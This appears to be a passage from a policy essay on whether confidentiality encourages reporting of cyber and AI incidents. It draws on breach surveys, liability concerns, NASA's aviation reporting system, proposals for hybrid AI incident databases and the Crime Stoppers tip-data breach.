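In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 40% of businesses and 36% of charities that had identified a breach or attack in the past year reported the most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation. About 1,000 businesses and 400 charities answered the questions on breaches. The other 60% of businesses were not necessarily hiding anything serious, since 72% of all the businesses needed no time to recover and the median cost was zero.

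Surveys by companies that sell security products find more fear of reporting. Keeper Security surveyed 400 security and IT leaders in 2023. It found non-reporting rates of 48% to the appropriate authorities and 41% to the organisation's own leadership, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *half cyberattacks go unreported* (2023). Edgar's *New Survey* lists the main reasons for not telling leadership as fear of repercussions (43%), thinking it unnecessary (36%) and forgetting (32%). Computer Weekly reports that organisations failed to report externally partly because they feared financial penalties and short-term damage to their reputation.

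A 2025 survey by VikingCloud found that 48% of cybersecurity leaders had not disclosed a "material" attack to their own executives or board, according to Tech.co's *48% of Cybersecurity Bosses Have Failed to Report a Cyberattack This Year*. The figure therefore does not measure reporting to outside bodies. As reasons for not disclosing, 40% cited fear of a punitive response from leadership and 44% cited worry about financial or reputational fallout. Lawyers quoted by SC Media cautioned that the study was narrow and gave no details of company size.

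Both figures for silence inside the company look high compared with the British survey, in which 81% of businesses with a breach had informed their directors. The vendors may have asked about more serious attacks, but they also benefit when the problem looks large.

The reasons quoted from the two vendor surveys don't include fear that the recipient would leak the report. Among British businesses that had a breach, only 3% reported reputational damage and 1% reported fines or related legal costs, the consequences that the vendors' respondents feared. This doesn't prove that the fears are exaggerated, because most of these businesses had told nobody outside the business about the breach.

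There appears to be no comparable survey for AI incidents. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which looks at India, lists likely barriers to reporting for telecoms companies, including damage to reputation, reprisals from regulators, legal consequences and blame from colleagues or supervisors. The list doesn't show how many companies each barrier stops.

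### Fears that better security cannot remove

Better security at the repository helps with only some of these fears.

| What the company or employee fears | Would a more secure repository help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| A thief or insider leaks the report | Yes | Reporting less detail |
| A customer's lawyer obtains the company's records | No | A law limiting the use of such records in court |
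| A regulator uses the report to impose a fine | No | A recipient that cannot punish, or a promise of leniency |
| Customers and investors learn of the incident | Only if they would learn of it through a leak | Publishing without the company's name |
| Sharing breaks competition law or a contract | No | Legal exemptions for sharing safety information |
| Managers punish the employee who reported | Only if they would learn the name through a leak | Protection against retaliation |

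Suppose the hypothetical broadband company, whose agent disclosed other customers' records, reports the incident to a perfectly secure repository, and one of those customers sues. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The customer's lawyer can ask for the company's own copy of the report and the notes used to write it, even if the repository has encrypted or deleted its copy. A rule like California's would not prevent this either, because it exempts reports from public-records requests but does not protect the developer's own files from discovery.

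Companies have some reason to fear publicity. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) cites studies in which companies' market value fell after they announced a breach, and notes that lost customer confidence can reduce revenue later. A confidential scheme can prevent these losses if nobody works out which company reported. Competition law and contracts are a separate obstacle to sharing information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests addressing them with clear rules on participation or "safe harbours" that would protect companies that share in good faith.

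### Why AI companies fear a written record

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, gives the most detailed account of how lawsuits deter AI companies from recording incidents. To win damages under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, a claimant must prove harm. An incident record can help a claimant because it documents harms and, if it is honest, explains what caused them. The companies that best understand AI failures therefore have the most reason not to record them.

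Recent cases have increased the danger. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product-liability suits. McGregor notes that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

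McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could improve a company's products, but other companies would learn nothing unless it shared the requirements. Involving lawyers also may not keep the incident records out of court, since legal privilege generally protects legal advice and communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts.

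People who work on AI policy disagree about how reporting incidents affects a company's risk of being sued. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that reporting could invite lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, argues that reporting reduces the risk, because a company that reported incidents, learned from others and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably.

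Both could be right about different incidents. A report helps the company's defence if the company then fixed the flaw quickly, but if it left the flaw in place, the report proves that it knew. Many AI weaknesses have no reliable fix, so companies may fear lawsuits most over the incidents that other companies most need to hear about.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, partly because companies fear liability. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to collect records of harmful products, and opponents still contest that authority. McGregor also asks governments to label the data explicitly as AI security-incident data, so that safety researchers do not have to fit their work into security methods.

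However, the label doesn't remove liability. The broadband company's incident was an attack, but it also harmed customers who could sue. McGregor's account of companies' motives is informed opinion, based on eight years of building the database and talking to researchers and governments. Nobody has counted how many companies it describes.

### Why aviation's figures cannot settle the question

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to NASA's programme briefings, the system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and roughly 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. These figures show that a confidential scheme can attract many reports, but not how many were submitted because of the confidentiality.

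NASA removes the names of pilots who file reports, and filing can also protect them from punishment. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 American reporting systems and lists both a shield from civil liability and immunity from FAA enforcement for NASA's. A pilot who has accidentally entered restricted airspace therefore has a reason to file even if they don't care about privacy. To separate the effect of confidentiality from that of legal protection, someone would have to change one and leave the other alone.

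The twentyfold growth in reports doesn't separate the effects of the two protections either. Both protections existed in the early years, so neither explains the later rise by itself. More flights and easier electronic filing probably account for some of it. Nobody knows how many reportable events go unreported, so a rise in reports could also reflect a rise in mistakes.

The FAA collected the reports itself when the programme began in 1975, then handed the job to NASA because it expected aviation workers to trust a neutral body more. This suggests that who receives the reports matters as well as what the recipient promises, although the decision was based on official judgement rather than an experiment.

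The comparison by Gailmard and colleagues also shows that legal protection doesn't require secrecy. The US system for reports of harm from vaccines makes its data public and shields both manufacturers and healthcare providers from civil liability. The system for drugs is also public and shields providers who report voluntarily. A legislature could do the same for AI companies, although their reports, unlike those about vaccines, might reveal unpatched vulnerabilities.

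### What secrecy costs people outside

Public incident records let outsiders check what companies claim. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An incident counts as missed if the company's filings did not disclose that type of risk. Outsiders could not make this comparison if the incidents were recorded only in a confidential scheme.

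The study also shows that public records are incomplete. They depend on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. The study's sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. The difference between this figure and the 40% of British businesses that told someone outside can't be credited to confidentiality, because the first figure counts incidents and the second counts businesses, and a business can tell an outside body without the public finding out.

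Openness also helps people protect themselves. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* cites a 2011 study that found that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches reduced identity theft. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, told Bloomberg Government that when companies hide breaches, only the attackers know about them. The broadband company's customers could watch for fraud if they knew their records had leaked. They would learn this from a private notice sent to each of them but not from an anonymous public entry, so protecting users does not always require a public report.

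Public data also let people judge regulators. If a regulator received ten reports about the same AI agent and did nothing, a confidential scheme would hide the regulator's failure along with the companies' names. Gailmard and colleagues note that outside experts use the public drug data to check regulators' findings. RADAR, a project by academic researchers, identified some harmful drug reactions sooner than the Food and Drug Administration did alone.

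People who work with AI risks already find that they have too little data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with prospective users of a monitoring system. These users relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and struggled to tell which risks were growing. Apart from features the project already planned, they most often asked for more incident data and better ways to filter it. A confidential scheme could meet some of this need by publishing counts, but counts would not give users the detail they need.

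### Confidential hubs and mixed systems

In a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a national hub, Croxton and colleagues expect confidentiality to overcome companies' fear of leaking sensitive information. Under their plan, a contributor could keep its report from other contributors, but it would lose its own early access to the hub's data unless it allowed the hub to share a redacted version anonymously.

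The hub would do less to address other fears. The proposal says its staff might pass relevant incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, but should take steps to limit retribution against companies that report incidents. It includes protection for employees who report their employers, but doesn't protect companies from lawsuits.

Confidentiality could increase reporting and still reduce the number of warnings companies receive, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2,000 companies run similar agents. An open scheme receives 40 reports a year and every company can read them, so it delivers 80,000 warnings. A confidential hub receives three times as many reports, though nobody knows whether secrecy would have that effect. Only its 500 members can read them, so it delivers 60,000 warnings. If the hub also turned half of its 120 reports into short anonymous warnings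 for everyone, the total would rise to 150,000 (60 × 2,000 + 60 × 500). The result depends as much on what the hub publishes as on how many reports it receives.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting because each has gaps on its own. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Citizen reporting to the public AI incident databases depends largely on media stories. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents.

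Gailmard and colleagues favour a similar mixture. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, while developers and users could report less serious ones voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and honestly would avoid punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent. Gailmard and colleagues would make some reports compulsory because they expect voluntary schemes to miss incidents even with legal protection. The duty would start narrow because they think a broad or vague one could discourage reporters or swamp the recipient with poor reports.

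A mixed system looks more promising than either an open or a confidential one because each channel can compensate for another's weakness. A legal duty to report brings in severe cases a company would rather hide, customers can reveal incidents it did not report, and a confidential channel can collect the technical detail. But a legal duty cannot make a frightened company write a candid report, and several accounts of one incident make it easier to identify the company.

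### Whether people stop reporting after a breach

If confidentiality encourages people to report, a serious breach should reduce the number of reports. The theft of millions of tips from the P3 platform could be used to test this, but no one appears to have published tip counts from before and after the theft for any programme that used the platform.

Any fall in tips in Canada would be hard to interpret, because many operators closed the line themselves. CityNews' *Toronto Crime Stoppers suspends accepting tips following massive data breach* (2026) reports that on 21 October the programme removed its online form and told its call centre to refuse tips, so a count of zero there that week would not show that people were unwilling to give them. Global News' *More Ontario police forces pause Crime Stoppers use after cyber breach* lists suspensions by police in Halton, Peel, York, London, Hamilton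 and Kingston. Calgary's police at first kept accepting tips, according to Global News' *Why some Canadian police are still promoting Crime Stoppers despite breach* (2026), but HeadTopics' *Calgary Police Service Suspends Crime Stoppers Partnership Following Major Data Breach* reports that they later suspended the service.

In March, police in Portland, Oregon, asked residents to avoid the platform temporarily and email them instead, although emailed tips would not be anonymous, according to Straight Arrow News' *Portland police urge residents to avoid Crime Stoppers following hack*. A fall in tips there could be due to residents following this request as much as to distrust.

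The remaining evidence is opinion, and the experts disagree. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant quoted by Langreo and Prothero, said that children would not trust an anonymous system that turned out not to be anonymous. The technology analyst Carmi Levy told Global News that the Crime Stoppers brand was "essentially dead", while Sean Sparling, a former deputy police chief, fully expected it to recover. Some people whose tips leaked now fear retaliation, according to Western Standard's *More than 1.5 million Crime Stoppers tips leaked in hack* (2026). One, who had submitted a tip about a case that led to a murder charge, worried about their family's safety. Such fear could easily stop a person from reporting again, but interviews with victims cannot show how many other people it would deter.

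Better evidence may already exist in the programmes' own records. Toronto kept accepting tips for seven months after the first press reports, and First Coast Crime Stoppers in Florida still invites them through the P3 app, according to WOKV's *First Coast Crime Stoppers helps clear 10,000 criminal cases*. Researchers could compare monthly tips at programmes that stayed open with those at similar programmes that used other software. They would also need to ask whether local people had heard about the breach, since a steady count might only mean that they had not.

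Even a good estimate would apply only partly to AI incidents. An employee who secretly reports an AI company is in much the same position as a tipster and might stop reporting after a breach. A company with a legal duty to report cannot stop, but it can send only the minimum the law requires. An AI scheme that counted only the reports it received after a breach would miss this, so it should also track how many contain enough detail to establish a cause.
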